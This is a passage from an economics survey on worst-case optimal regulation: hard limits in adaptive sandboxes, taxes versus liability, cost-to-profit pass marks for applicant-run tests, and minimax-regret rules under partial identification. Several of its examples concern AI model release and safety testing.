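firm: pl − (1 − p)l², which is highest at l = p/(2(1 − p)),

or at l = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With even odds and no further evidence, the firm chooses a level of 0.5, and the regulator's payoff is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125. A limit at 1/6, the regulator's own favourite, raises it to about 0.042.

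If the regulator expects to get evidence of its own, the limit can change. Suppose a public test at level 0.1 passes 90 per cent of safe technologies and 30 per cent of dangerous ones. After a pass, the probability of safety is 75 per cent and the regulator prefers a level of 0.5. After a fail, the probability is 12.5 per cent and the regulator wants to stop at once. The sandbox therefore has a limit of 0.1 that rises to 0.5 if the technology passes. If the firm learns no more than the regulator does, the expected payoff is 0.107.

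### Why no rule guarantees more

The proof begins with a firm that knows only what the regulator knows. Under any rule, this firm stops at a level that depends only on the regulator's evidence. The regulator could choose that level itself, so no rule guarantees more than the regulator would get by controlling development directly. In the example without a test, this upper bound is 0.042.

A sandbox reaches the bound if its limit is where the regulator would have stopped under direct control. If the firm continues to the limit, the outcome is the same as under direct control. If it stops earlier, even though continuing is free, it must expect no benefit from continuing. Continuing is a gamble that does good if the technology is safe and harm if it is dangerous. The regulator likes that gamble less than the firm does, so with the firm's information it would stop too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove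 this for every way the firm might learn, including cases where it continues only to see the next results. An early stop is therefore never worse for the regulator than continuing to the limit, and the regulator's average payoff cannot fall below the bound.

Suppose the firm learns at the start that the technology has only a 20 per cent chance of being safe. The firm then stops at 0.125. The regulator would have preferred 0.042, but its expected payoff of −0.013 is still better than the −0.033 it would get at the limit.

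The limit does not depend on g, so the guarantee holds for every firm less risk-averse than the regulator. Randomising the rule or asking the firm to report what it knows would not improve the guarantee, because in the worst case the firm has nothing to report. A sandbox with a fixed limit resembles the interval that Holmström's principal would choose.

### Weak optimism

A firm with good news will want to go past the limit. If it now thinks the technology is 90 per cent likely to be safe, it would choose level 1, and so would a regulator with the same information. At 55 per cent, the firm would choose 0.61 and the regulator only 0.20. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this second case *weak optimism*, where the firm is confident enough to continue but not enough for the regulator to agree. The regulator cannot tell the two cases apart, because the firm asks for a higher limit in both.

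Weak optimism means that safety tests can make matters worse. Suppose there is no limit, and at level 0.5 the firm runs a private test that catches half of all dangerous technologies and no safe ones. If the test finds nothing, the probability of safety rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the firm goes on to level 1. The regulator's average payoff is then −0.44, compared with −0.125 if the firm had never run the test. The test stops some dangerous projects at 0.5, where the firm would have stopped anyway, and leads the firm to take the other dangerous projects to level 1.

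In the worst case, bad news arrives gradually, at a rate that makes a firm just willing to continue as long as it has heard none. Every safe technology then reaches level 1, and without a limit, half of the dangerous ones do too. The table compares three rules. The tax of 1/3 per unit would make a firm that learns nothing choose level 1/6. For each rule, the middle column assumes that bad news arrives at the rate that keeps the firm willing to continue.

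| Rule | Firm learns nothing | Weak optimism | Firm learns the truth at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −0.125 | −0.625 | 0.5 |
| Tax of 1/3 per unit | 0.042 | −0.17 | 0.5 |
| Limit at 1/6 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.083 |

The tax corrects the firm's choice at even odds, but as the firm grows more confident, it will pay the tax to choose levels that the regulator would still reject. The limit prevents this, but it causes a large loss if the firm knows the truth, because it also holds back technologies the firm knows are safe.

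The damage from weak optimism grows with the technology's highest possible level. If that level were 10 instead of 1, the payoff without a rule would be −9.6. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the firm's preferences are also unknown, the worst case without a hard limit gets worse without bound as the highest level rises, provided that the possible loss outgrows the possible gain. A small difference in risk aversion between the regulator and the firm can be enough for this to happen. In one of their examples, consumption grows exponentially with the level if the technology is safe and shrinks at the same rate if it is dangerous. If the regulator's coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 and the firm's is 1.6, the worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 as the highest level rises. If the firm's is 1.4, the payoff falls without bound.

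Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that weak optimism is natural when disasters are rare and extreme, as with engineered pandemics or misaligned AI, because each year without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident. They also consider weak optimism consistent with the behavior of some AI scientists, who warn about the dangers of powerful systems and keep building them. The same behavior would also make sense if these scientists had good grounds for confidence, or expected rivals to continue even if they stopped.

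### Subsidies inside the limit

Infinitely many other rules give the same guarantee as the adaptive sandbox. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a rule achieves the best guarantee against every firm only if it has the same hard limit as the sandbox and always lets the firm reach that limit on terms at least as good as stopping early. For instance, the regulator could pay a subsidy for every unit up to the limit.

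Such a subsidy can make the regulator worse off without changing the guarantee. Suppose the regulator in the example pays 1/3 per unit up to 1/6. A firm that discovers the technology is dangerous would then go to 1/6 instead of stopping at 0. If the firm learns the truth at once, the subsidy lowers the regulator's payoff from 0.083 to 0.042, although the guarantee is 0.042 either way.

More generally, the sandbox *dominates* the other rules with the same guarantee, meaning it is at least as good for the regulator whatever the firm learns and wants, and strictly better in some cases. The comparison excludes irregular rules, whose taxes rise and fall more than once. It also excludes rules with a lower guarantee, such as the tax in the table, which can do much better than the sandbox when the firm is well informed.

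A regulator may be tempted to change the rule halfway. With the subsidy, it would want to cancel the remaining payments so that a firm with bad news would stop. The sandbox is *time-consistent*: at no point would another rule be better for every firm the regulator still considers possible. If the firm stops early, the regulator can infer that its own preferred stopping point has passed, so it has no reason to offer better terms, and the firm cannot win concessions by pausing. If the firm reaches the limit, it may be only weakly optimistic, so raising the limit would not be better for every possible firm. When the number of possible levels is finite, the sandbox is the only time-consistent rule among those with the best guarantee against every firm.

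But a regulator that puts probabilities on what firms know may still want to change the limit. If it thinks that half of all firms learn the truth at once and half learn nothing, then a technology that reaches the limit has a 2/3 probability of being safe, because some dangerous ones have already dropped out. The regulator would now prefer a level of 1/3, twice the limit. Firms that expect the regulator to raise the limit will treat it as less binding.

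### What the regulator has to know

The regulator needs a level that it can measure and enforce. In a drug trial this can be the number of patients, but AI development has no equally obvious scale, so regulators use stand-ins such as the computing power used in training. If the regulator's measure captures only half of the development in the example, a limit of 1/6 allows an actual level of 1/3, and the payoff drops from 0.042 to 0. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their result to technologies with several dimensions, where the limit becomes a boundary surface, but only for a regulator that doesn't learn. The case for stopping early is also weaker when a developer can withdraw the technology, which is possible with a hosted service but not with model weights that people have already downloaded.

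The case for a limit also requires the firm to be more willing to take risks than the regulator. That is plausible for a firm in a race, but not for one that would bear the full blame for an accident while most of the benefits go to others. If the firm in the example counted the whole loss and only a third of the gain, it would stop at 1/18 and the regulator would get 0.023, less than the sandbox is supposed to guarantee. Such a firm needs a subsidy, because a limit would not make it go further.

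The regulator can never move the limit without evidence of its own. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish technologies like drugs, where trials produce evidence that both sides can read, from opaque ones like AI, where it is unclear what the next generation of models will reveal about later ones. They recommend that regulators of opaque technologies invest in learning more. They also argue that a regulator loses little by choosing a robust rule in either case. A regulator that learns fast soon raises the limit on a safe technology, and one that learns slowly would face terrible worst cases without a limit. They support the second claim with a result that even a regulator maximising its average payoff would impose a hard limit if its beliefs about firms were spread widely enough. But that result shows only that the limit would be finite. It could be far above the sandbox's limit, so the regulator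 may lose a lot by choosing the robust rule.

The model's regulator is unsure what the firm will learn and want, but has a definite probability that the technology is safe, and the limit is not robust to errors in that probability. With even odds of safety, a limit of 1/6 guarantees an expected payoff of 0.042, but if the true probability is 20 per cent and the firm learns nothing, the expected payoff is −0.033. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters whose upper and lower quartiles for the extreme risks of AI differed by a factor of about 100. A maximin regulator that considered every probability possible would set the limit at zero. So the theory gives a reason for having a hard limit, but where to set it depends on the regulator's beliefs about the danger.

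### The case for taxes and liability

Other economists have modelled AI regulation on the assumption that everyone knows how evidence will arrive and that the firm knows no more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo name Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, Joshua Gans, and João Guerreiro and colleagues. The case for a limit is then much weaker, because a tax can make up for the harm that the firm ignores and still leave it free to go further if the news is good. Even when the firm has private information, a regulator that knows how the firm learns can often do better than a limit. A regulator that knows the firm will learn the truth at once need not intervene, since the firm in the example then goes to 1 or stays at 0 on its own. In less extreme cases where the regulator doesn't learn and the firm's beliefs move smoothly, the best rule is a tax that varies with the level, but its shape depends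 heavily on how the firm learns.

Liability, which Gans has proposed for AI, requires the regulator to know less. Suppose the firm in the example has to pay damages of 2l² if the technology turns out to be dangerous. It then takes the whole loss into account, so it wants what the regulator wants. The regulator's payoff is 0.5 if the firm learns the truth and 0.042, the minimum, if the firm learns nothing. Liability is better for the regulator than the limit, as long as the firm can pay the damages.

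Koh and Sanguanmoo object that courts may be weak and firms may be unable to pay. If the firm can pay at most 0.1, it goes back to level 0.5, because once damages reach that limit, further harm costs it nothing more. They also point out that a court can assess damages only after development has gone far enough to reveal whether the technology is dangerous, which is what the regulator wanted to avoid. The objection is strong for catastrophic harms and weak for harms that show up early and that insurance can cover.

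A limit can also make liability workable. With a limit of 0.22, the firm's 0.1 covers the damages at every permitted level, so its interests match the regulator's. The guarantee is still 0.042, but if the firm learns the truth at once, the regulator gets 0.11 instead of the 0.083 from the limit of 1/6 alone.

### When nobody knows who causes the harm

A regulator may know how much harm an activity does on average but not who causes it. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Kang (2026) studies a good whose users differ both in how much they want and in how much harm they do per unit. The regulator knows the distribution of demand and the average harm per unit, μ, but not how demand and harm are related. It can set any price schedule, however complicated, and wants to maximize welfare in the worst case.

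The best rule is a ceiling on each person's use, with no tax below it. In the worst case, the heaviest users cause all the harm, so total harm is μ times the largest quantity that anyone uses. A ceiling reduces this harm by limiting that quantity. Taxing lighter users as well would discourage use that they value without reducing the worst-case harm further.

If the regulator knows that heavier users do less harm per unit, the worst case is that harm per unit is unrelated to use. Every user then does the average harm μ per unit, and the best rule is a uniform tax of μ per unit instead of a ceiling. The ceiling remains optimal if heavier users do more harm per unit.

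For example, suppose half of all users would choose 1 unit and half would choose 3. A person who would choose a units gets a benefit of aq − q²/2 from using q units, and average harm is 0.5 per unit. The table gives the guaranteed welfare per person.

| Rule | Relation unknown | Heavier users do less harm per unit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Tax of 0.5 per unit | 1.13 | 1.63 |
| Ceiling of 2 units | 1.25 | 1.50 |

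For activities that benefit others, the best rule is a floor instead of a ceiling. Because each person either gets a vaccine or doesn't, a floor on vaccination means either a mandate or no intervention. Kang suggests that the people most eager to get a COVID-19 vaccine may already have been the most careful, so a subsidy could have missed those whose vaccination mattered most. People who want the mpox vaccine, however, may be at higher risk of catching and spreading the disease, in which case a uniform subsidy is better.

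The hard ceiling depends on the possibility that a few people do enormous harm per unit. If the regulator knows upper and lower bounds on the harm per unit, a gentler rule is optimal. Kang derives this rule for benefits, where the regulator subsidises the first units at the highest possible benefit and all further units at the lowest. For harms, the same reasoning gives a tax at the lower bound up to some quantity and at the upper bound beyond it. This tax becomes a ceiling only when the higher rate exceeds what anyone would pay for another unit.

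Under this theory, a cap on each customer's use is the better rule for an AI provider that has no idea who misuses its service. If the provider has evidence that misuse takes few requests and that most heavy customers are ordinary businesses, a charge per request is better. Both results assume that the harm from one customer is proportional to use, which would not hold if a single request could yield instructions for a weapon.

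Worst-case reasoning doesn't always favour regulating quantities over prices. *Robust Procurement* compares the two for a monopolist with unknown costs and finds that they give the same guarantee, so the regulator has to choose between them using its best estimate of the market. Fixing quantities is better if the seller's markups would be high, while regulating prices is better if demand is very uncertain, because it lets quantities adjust.

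### Regulatory sandboxes in practice

Governments already run regulatory sandboxes, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, defines as supervised spaces where companies can test innovations in real-world conditions before they go on the market. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one for financial technology in 2016. Firms could try out products for six months with fewer regulatory burdens than usual, and then apply for full approval. Some countries also cap the number of customers or the volume of deposits. Koh and Sanguanmoo find a close match to their rule in American drug trials, where a drug goes to more people in each phase, the company can stop at any time, and the regulator decides whether the next phase may begin.

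Article 57 of the EU's AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running, alone or with other states, by 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The deadline is now 2 August 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. A new paragraph in Article 57 also lets the EU's AI Office set up a Union-level sandbox for certain AI systems (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). Regulatory sandboxes in general allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, and member states agreed on common principles for them in December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

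Unlike the adaptive sandbox, an Article 57 sandbox doesn't cap the technology. Firms choose whether to enter, and outside it they can develop their systems as far as the ordinary rules allow. The scheme helps firms comply with those rules. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, it also requires authorities to take a firm's exit report positively into account, to speed up the later assessment of its product. If a firm can earn this advantage only by completing the trial, the advantage works like a subsidy inside the limit and gives the firm a reason to continue after bad results.

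Evidence on whether sandboxes work is thin. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* reviews ten years of them and finds that most of the research measures benefits to the participating firms. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that British firms raised more money after entering the sandbox, about 15 per cent more according to Koh and Sanguanmoo. The economists could not rule out that investors simply treated admission as an endorsement, and warned that their results do not show that sandboxes improve welfare overall. In its favourable 2017 report, the Financial Conduct Authority was assessing its own scheme. An international trial of cross-border testing attracted 38 applications, of which 9 passed the assessment and 2 reached live testing. No second round followed.

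Allen also doubts how much regulators learn, because the firms in a sandbox are not representative and close contact with them invites regulatory capture. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote her complaint that regulators became "cheerleaders and sponsors" of the products they had admitted, and interpret this behavior as a case of subsidies inside the limit. Their theory would explain why such sandboxes let harmful products through. But none of the studies Allen reviews measures whether firms in a sandbox abandon bad products sooner, or whether regulators tighten the limits when their own evidence becomes unfavorable.

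## When does a pass mark deter bad applicants?

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator changes the limit only in response to its own evidence, but many regulators rely on tests that the applicant pays for. A drug company runs the clinical trial of its own drug, and usually knows more about the drug beforehand than the regulator does. The pass mark then affects which products companies put forward as well as which ones pass.

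*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) models this as a game. The regulator first commits to a test. A company that knows how good its product is then decides whether to pay for a trial, whose results it cannot falsify. If the product passes, the company makes a profit, and the regulator gains if the product is good and loses if it is bad. If the company doesn't run a trial or the product fails, the regulator gets zero.

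### The cost-to-profit rule

Write c for the cost of the trial, b for the profit from approval and A for the probability that a bad product passes. A company that knows its product is bad expects Ab − c from applying, so it stays away if

A < c/b.

In statistics, the *level* of a test is the highest probability with which any bad product can pass it. To deter bad applicants, the level should not exceed the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. If the trial costs 10 and approval is worth 100, the limit is 10 per cent. An applicant whose bad product has a 5 per cent chance of passing receives 5 on average and so loses 5 overall. If the chance is 20 per cent, the applicant receives 20 on average and gains 10.

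Any test that satisfies the inequality is a maximin rule. The regulator can't guarantee a payoff above zero, because every potential applicant might have a bad product, and its payoff never falls below zero if only companies with good products apply. Manski's objection that a maximin planner ignores trial results doesn't apply here, because companies with bad products don't seek approval.

Many tests satisfy the inequality, but under the monotone likelihood ratio condition the regulator needs to consider only cutoffs on the trial's result. The best pass mark is the one at which a company with a product of zero value breaks even. If results follow a bell curve, this is 1.28 standard errors above zero in the example, which corresponds to the 10 per cent level. A lower pass mark attracts slightly harmful products. A higher one is still maximin but needlessly turns away good products. A product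 whose true benefit is 0.2 standard errors passes 14 per cent of the time at the 10 per cent level, often enough to justify paying for the trial. At the 5 per cent level it passes only 7 per cent of the time, and the company drops it.

A regulator that puts probabilities on the quality of potential applicants should set a lower pass mark than one that plans for the worst case. Slightly lowering the mark makes every good product more likely to pass, and the only bad products it lets in do almost no harm. Tetenov proves that the two pass marks converge as the share of bad products among potential applications approaches one. It can be reasonable to assume that nearly all potential applications are bad, since anyone could think up thousands of useless school reforms. But the assumption is hard to check, because the regulator doesn't see the potential applicants who stay away.

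A later version, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), puts the level at about 15 per cent for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually precedes a drug's approval. The conventional 5 per cent is stricter. But drugs differ widely from the average. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) calculates what a company would earn on average by submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of American drug approval. It assumes the trials cost 50 million dollars, since a bluffing company would keep them small and cheap.

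| Requirement | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth 1 billion | Approval worth 10 billion | Approval worth 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −49 million | −44 million | +13 million |
| Success in one stricter trial | 0.5% | −45 million | 0 | +450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −1 million | +444 million | +4,900 million |

The last requirement is looser than the regulator's usual practice, although the regulator did approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after only one of two trials had succeeded. A level that fails to deter applicants with ineffective drugs can let many of those drugs through. In another of their examples, a trial costs 10 million dollars, approval is worth a billion, and 5 per cent of ineffective drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones pass. If 20 ineffective drugs are tested for every effective one, 56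 per cent of approved drugs are ineffective.

### Cheap tests and large profits

Suppose that safety-testing an AI model costs its developer 1 million and that releasing the model earns 5 billion. The level is then 1 in 5,000, or 0.02 per cent. With bell-curve scores, the pass mark rises from 1.04 standard errors at Tetenov's 15 per cent to 3.54. To keep a good model's chance of passing at 80 per cent, the test needs about 5.4 times as many observations. Or suppose that an unsafe model fails 1 per cent of the test's tasks, and that a single failure is enough to reject it. The test then needs 189 tasks at 15 per cent and 848 at 0.02 per cent. In both cases the test only has to be about five times as long, although the ratio of profit to cost is 750 times as high as for the average drug trial.

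Only money that the developer spends after learning that the model is bad counts towards c. Training may cost far more than testing, but the developer has already spent that money when it decides whether to apply. If a public body runs the test for free, c is close to zero, and only a test that a bad model can never pass will deter. A fee would restore the deterrent. If applying cost 250 million in total, a 5 per cent level would be strict enough again.

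Tetenov describes an extreme version of this, for a case where good products earn more than bad ones and applicants know which kind they have. The regulator can then require every applicant to spend exactly what a worthless product would earn, and approve everyone who does, regardless of the data. This fails if a dangerous model earns as much as a safe one, which may happen while the danger is hidden.

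The pass mark also has to deter applicants with every kind of bad product. If the test doesn't measure what makes a model dangerous, the model passes almost every time and no pass mark deters its developer.

### Licences that depend on the evidence

A regulator can also approve a product in part. In Bates and colleagues' model, the company pays C for a trial that produces evidence Z, and may then earn at most f(Z). The function f, which they call a licence, deters companies with bad products if

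average of f(Z) ≤ C for every bad product.

Dividing this condition by C gives the definition of an e-value, so the licences that deter bad applicants are exactly the e-values multiplied by the cost of the trial. The pass/fail test in the first example is one of them. A bad product passes 10 per cent of the time and then earns 100. Since the trial costs 10, the e-value is 10 after a pass and 0 after a fail. Another licence allows a profit of 50 after moderate evidence and 100 after strong evidence. If a bad product produces moderate evidence 4 per cent of the time and strong evidence 8 per cent of the time, it earns an average of 2 + 8 = 10, which again just covers the cost.

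Bates and colleagues prove that a menu of licences is maximin if and only if every licence on it deters bad applicants. The regulator can therefore let the company propose any licence and check only that it deters bad applicants. Offering all such licences attracts as many good applicants as possible, and is the best policy if the benefit to society grows in proportion to the profit the regulator allows.

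A company that can earn at most R and wants the highest average profit will then choose a pass/fail test. Its problem is the one Neyman and Pearson solved, with C/R as the false-alarm rate. This result assumes that all bad products produce the same distribution of evidence. A risk-averse company would give up some average profit for a licence that gradually allows higher earnings as the evidence gets stronger. Such partial licences also require a regulator that can limit earnings, for instance by restricting sales to some patients. The American drug regulator doesn't cap profits.

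### Payments in stages

A company that watches the results as they arrive can stop as soon as they look favourable. An ordinary 10 per cent test then no longer deters bad applicants, because a bad product has more than a 10 per cent chance of being above the pass mark at some point. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) look for contracts under which no bad applicant can expect a profit, no matter when it stops. If the company receives a single payment when it stops, these contracts are exactly the e-processes multiplied by the entry cost C.

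Paying along the way is harder, because the regulator can't reclaim a payment when later evidence is worse. One solution is to promise a payment r₁ the first time the e-process reaches a₁, a payment r₂ the first time it reaches a₂, and so on. By Ville's inequality, a bad product ever reaches a₁ with a probability of at most 1/a₁, so the contract deters if

r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C.

Suppose C is 10 and the two evidence levels are 5 and 20. A payment of 25 at the first level uses 25/5 = 5 of the budget, and a payment of 100 at the second uses 100/20 = 5. A bad applicant receives at most 10 on average, which is what it paid to enter, while a good product that reaches both levels earns 125. The regulator could instead pay 200 at the second level and nothing at the first, since each unit paid at the first level uses as much of the budget as four units at the second.

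For an AI model, the two payments could be a limited release and then a general one, if the regulator can cap the earnings from each. But the contract limits the average payout, not the harm. If a developer wrongly believes that its model is safe, the model may have up to a 20 per cent chance of reaching the limited release. Chugg and colleagues also assume that the company pays only at entry. Bates and colleagues' multi-round version allows a cost in each round but fixes the number of rounds in advance.

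### Where a single level falls short

Many developers only suspect that their product is bad. With a cost of 10, a profit of 100 and a 5 per cent level, a company will apply even if it is 94 per cent sure that its product is bad, provided that a good product would certainly pass. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, use this to bound the share of bad products among those approved, which is at most 47 per cent in this case. If the harm from approving a bad product equals the benefit from approving a good one, the highest maximin level falls from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent. If the harm is four times the benefit, the level falls to 2.2 per cent.

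Tetenov finds that the original rule still holds despite such doubts if results follow a bell curve, the regulator's payoff is proportional to the product's benefit, and the company's profit doesn't rise at an increasing rate with that benefit. In Tetenov's counterexample, which violates the last condition, a product has a 90 per cent chance of being harmful and earning nothing, and a 10 per cent chance of being beneficial and earning 10. A worthless product would earn 1 and the trial costs 0.5, so the rule sets the level at 50 per cent. The company then expects to gain 0.34 by applying, even though the regulator expects to lose 0.06. An AI developer with a small chance of an enormous profit is in a similar position.

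Companies also choose the size of their trials. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, show that a company with a bad product always runs the smallest trial allowed, because a larger trial costs more and makes the product less likely to pass. A product exactly as good as existing ones passes with a probability equal to the level, at any trial size. The break-even level is therefore the cost of the smallest permitted trial divided by the revenue from approval, so a regulator that demands larger trials can set a looser level and still deter bad applicants. Below the break-even level, making the test stricter never helps, because there are no bad applicants to deter.

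For a cancer drug with revenue of about 5 billion dollars, Hossain and colleagues put this level between 10 and 20 per cent. But their median fixed cost of about 650 million dollars includes research and development, and that part of the cost deters only a company that knows before developing the drug that it won't work. With Bates and colleagues' figure of 50 million dollars for the trials alone, the level would be 1 per cent. Regulators may also misread the effects of loosening the level, which can *raise* the failure rate among good products whose makers apply, because it attracts products that are only slightly better than existing ones and often fail.

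Risk-averse applicants are easier to deter. Under logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion, a company with a wealth of 20 that knows its product is bad would stay away at any level up to 29 per cent. With a wealth of 1,000, it would stay away only up to 10.4 per cent, so risk aversion matters little for a rich developer. Shi and colleagues warn that a regulator that underestimates risk aversion may choose a level so strict that nobody applies. The cost-to-profit rule still deters every risk-averse company with a bad product, but it may not deter a company whose investors bear part of the cost. If they bear half of the cost of 10, the level has to fall to 5 per cent.

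When applicants differ, a regulator can offer several tests at different prices. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, design menus from which each applicant picks the test level the regulator would choose if it knew how confident that applicant was. If the market fixes the profit from approval, more confident applicants pay a surcharge for a looser test. Suppose approval is worth 100 and the scores of good and bad products are two standard deviations apart. The table gives each company's expected profit.

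| Company's own view | 1% level, price 8 | 10% level, price 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Product is bad with probability 0.8 | +0.2 | −9.7 |
| Product is bad with probability 0.2 | +22.0 | +30.1 |

The looser test raises the confident company's chance of passing by 33 percentage points and the doubtful company's by 15, so with any surcharge between 15 and 33, only the confident company will pay for the looser test. A company that is certain its product is bad loses money on both tests. The method works only while loosening the level helps good products more than bad ones, which in this example holds up to a level of about 16 per cent. The regulator must also know how often good products pass at each level, which is hard to establish for a new kind of test.

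### Testing many products at once

A company may test one drug in ten groups of patients and seek a separate approval for each. Davide Viviano, Kaspar Wüthrich and Paul Niehaus study such cases in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2024). Shi and colleagues report that the best level in that paper depends on the applicant's cost and the number of hypotheses. The cost-to-profit rule explains why. If each approval is worth 100 and the drug works in none of the groups, the company expects 10 × 100 × A from ten tests at level A. If each test costs 10, the total cost is 100 and the level can stay at 10 per cent. If a single trial costing 10 covers all ten groups, the level has to fall to 1 per cent, which matches the usual Bonferroni correction of dividing the level by the number of tests. If the first group costs 10 and each further group adds 2, the total is 28 and the level is 2.8 per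 cent.

Automated tests of AI models are close to the case with a single shared cost, because a developer can run the same test on ten versions of a model for little more than the price of testing one. If one model instead has to pass ten different safety tests before its release, a model that is dangerous in every respect would almost never get through, even if each test is set at a loose level. But a model that is dangerous in only one respect may easily pass the other nine tests, so each test has to be strict enough on its own to deter the developer.

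## When is the worst-case optimal rule not a threshold?

A cutoff is useful only if enough data would show whether an effect is positive or negative. In that case, a plain cutoff can also be the minimax-regret rule, as Canner showed in 1970 and Jörg Stoye and Aleksey Tetenov later showed for other cases. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026) describes Stoye's exact rule for a trial that assigns a new or an old treatment at random and records only success or failure. The planner subtracts failures from successes in each group and adopts the new treatment if its total is higher. This is still a cutoff rule, but the cutoff applies to the difference in totals instead of the difference in success rates. The two give the same decision when the groups are equal in size, but may not otherwise. If 13 of 20 patients recover on the new treatment and 19 of 30 on the old one, the totals are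 6 and 8, so the planner keeps the old treatment despite its slightly lower success rate.

### A range that no data can narrow

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a new AI model may replace an old one. Replacing the old model would change welfare by between −2 and +3, and no available test can narrow this range, perhaps because people will use the new model in ways that no test reproduces. This is a case of *partial identification*, in which even unlimited data would leave the sign of the effect unknown.

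The largest possible regret is 2 if everyone gets the new model and 3 if nobody does. The regulator could instead give the model to a randomly chosen share a of users. The regret is then 2a if the effect is −2 and 3(1 − a) if it is +3. The largest possible regret is lowest at a = 0.6, where both equal 1.2. A maximin regulator would keep the old model, because any release might do harm.

For a range that includes zero, the minimax-regret share is

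upper end / (upper end − lower end).

If the range is −1 to +4, the share rises to 80 per cent, and if it is 0 to +5, the share reaches 100 per cent. The decision therefore changes gradually instead of switching at one point.

Manski derived this formula for a planner who knows the range exactly. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) adds noisy data. In the simplest version of its model, a test gives an estimate Y with standard error σ, and the real effect may differ from the tested effect by up to k. An estimate of 0.5 with k = 2.5 again gives the range from −2 to +3. The paper applies the three usual criteria for choosing a rule.

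The weakest criterion is admissibility, which rejects a rule only if some other rule is never worse and sometimes better. When the effect is identified, only cutoff rules are admissible, by Karlin and Rubin's theorem. Under partial identification every rule is admissible, even one that releases the model only when the estimate is negative. When the tested effect is near zero, the actual effect could be positive or negative, so another rule could do worse by releasing the model either less or more often. To never be worse, it must release exactly as often as the original rule for every tested effect near zero, and with normally distributed data only the original rule does that.

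Maximin keeps the old model whatever the test shows, which is Manski's objection to it.

Minimax regret uses the data. If k is less than about 1.25σ, the only optimal rule is to release when the estimate is above zero. If k is larger, infinitely many rules tie, and every one of them that releases more as the estimate rises must sometimes randomise. One of them gives the model to a share

Φ(Y / √(2k²/π − σ²)),

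where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Another gives it to nobody when Y is below −ρ, to everybody when Y is above ρ, and to a share (Y + ρ)/(2ρ) in between, where ρ is the positive solution of

ρ = k(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)).

The two rules can differ in clear cases. With k = 2.5 and σ = 1, an estimate of 3 means the effect is probably between 0.5 and 5.5. The first rule still withholds the model from 4 per cent of users, while the second releases it to everyone.

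Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the second rule because it randomises least. Among optimal rules whose share rises symmetrically around zero, and most steeply there, it has the narrowest range of estimates that lead to a partial release. It never randomises when the estimated range excludes zero, and only sometimes does when the range includes zero. For example, when σ = 1.5, ρ is 2.09. An estimate of 2.2 exceeds ρ, so the regulator releases the model to everyone, even though the estimated range of −0.3 to 4.7 includes zero.

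A regulator could carry out this rule with a random threshold, drawing a cutoff between −ρ and ρ and releasing the model if the estimate exceeds it. In *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) approximate the exact optimum by randomizing over cutoffs from a fine grid.

Sometimes minimax regret does not narrow the choice of rule. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) considers a planner who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. If the data come from a trial with treated and untreated groups, every rule is then minimax-regret optimal, including those that ignore the trial.

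### When hedging begins

Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, gives a general condition for when the regulator should randomise. Let ω(ε) be the largest effect that is possible when the expected test results are within ε of zero. If errors follow a bell curve with known variance, and the set of possible states is convex and symmetric around zero, then under some smoothness conditions randomising begins when

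σ < √(2/π) × ω(0)/ω′(0).

Here ω(0), the largest possible effect when the expected results are zero, measures how much the data leave uncertain, and ω′(0) measures how fast the largest possible effect grows as the expected results move away from zero. In the example, ω(ε) = 2.5 + ε, so the regulator should randomise when the standard error is below 1.995.

| Standard error | Best share at an estimate of 0.5 | Largest regret, best rule | Largest regret, cutoff at zero |
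|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 62% | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.25 | 2.25 |

The regulator should be more decisive when the data are worse because, as Yata explains, precise data make a cutoff's mistakes predictable. Suppose the standard error is 0.1 and the tested effect is −0.21. The estimate is then below zero 98 per cent of the time, so a regulator with a cutoff at zero almost always refuses a model whose real effect could be as high as +2.29. With a standard error of 2, the estimate would often be above zero by luck, so the decision would vary without deliberate randomising. Yata shows that the first of the two formulas above is equivalent to adding artificial noise to the estimate until its standard deviation reaches 1.995, and then applying a cutoff at zero. Nobody in Yata's setup is trying to exploit the regulator, so the only reason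 to randomise is that the regulator doesn't know the real effect.

The table also shows that once the standard error is below 1.995, repeating the same test leaves the largest regret at k/2. Only a more realistic test, with a smaller k, would lower it.

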